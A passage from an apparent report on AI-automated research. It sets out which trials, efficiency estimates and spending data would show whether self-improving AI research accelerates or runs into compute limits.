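People who think the feedback is too weak should reconsider if a controlled trial found that one more index point raised a laboratory's research output by 15% or more. The trial would have to randomly assign teams the older or newer model and measure finished research, because lines of code and staff surveys leave out the other inputs. A series of swap tests in which each new improver had a larger advantage than the last would be even more direct evidence. Anthropic's speed-up test has part of this design, but it measures how much faster a program runs, not how much better a successor model is.

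People who expect self-sustaining acceleration should become less confident if those advantages stay flat or shrink while models keep improving on benchmarks. Slow progress in efficiency would be even stronger evidence against their view. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of this rate for language models range from about threefold to tenfold a year, partly because developers no longer disclose how much compute they use for training.

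The dispute over compute needs different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on spending to run agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone helped little, adding many automated researchers would probably help little too. If it helped almost as much as doubling both, the shortage of chips would be a much weaker objection.
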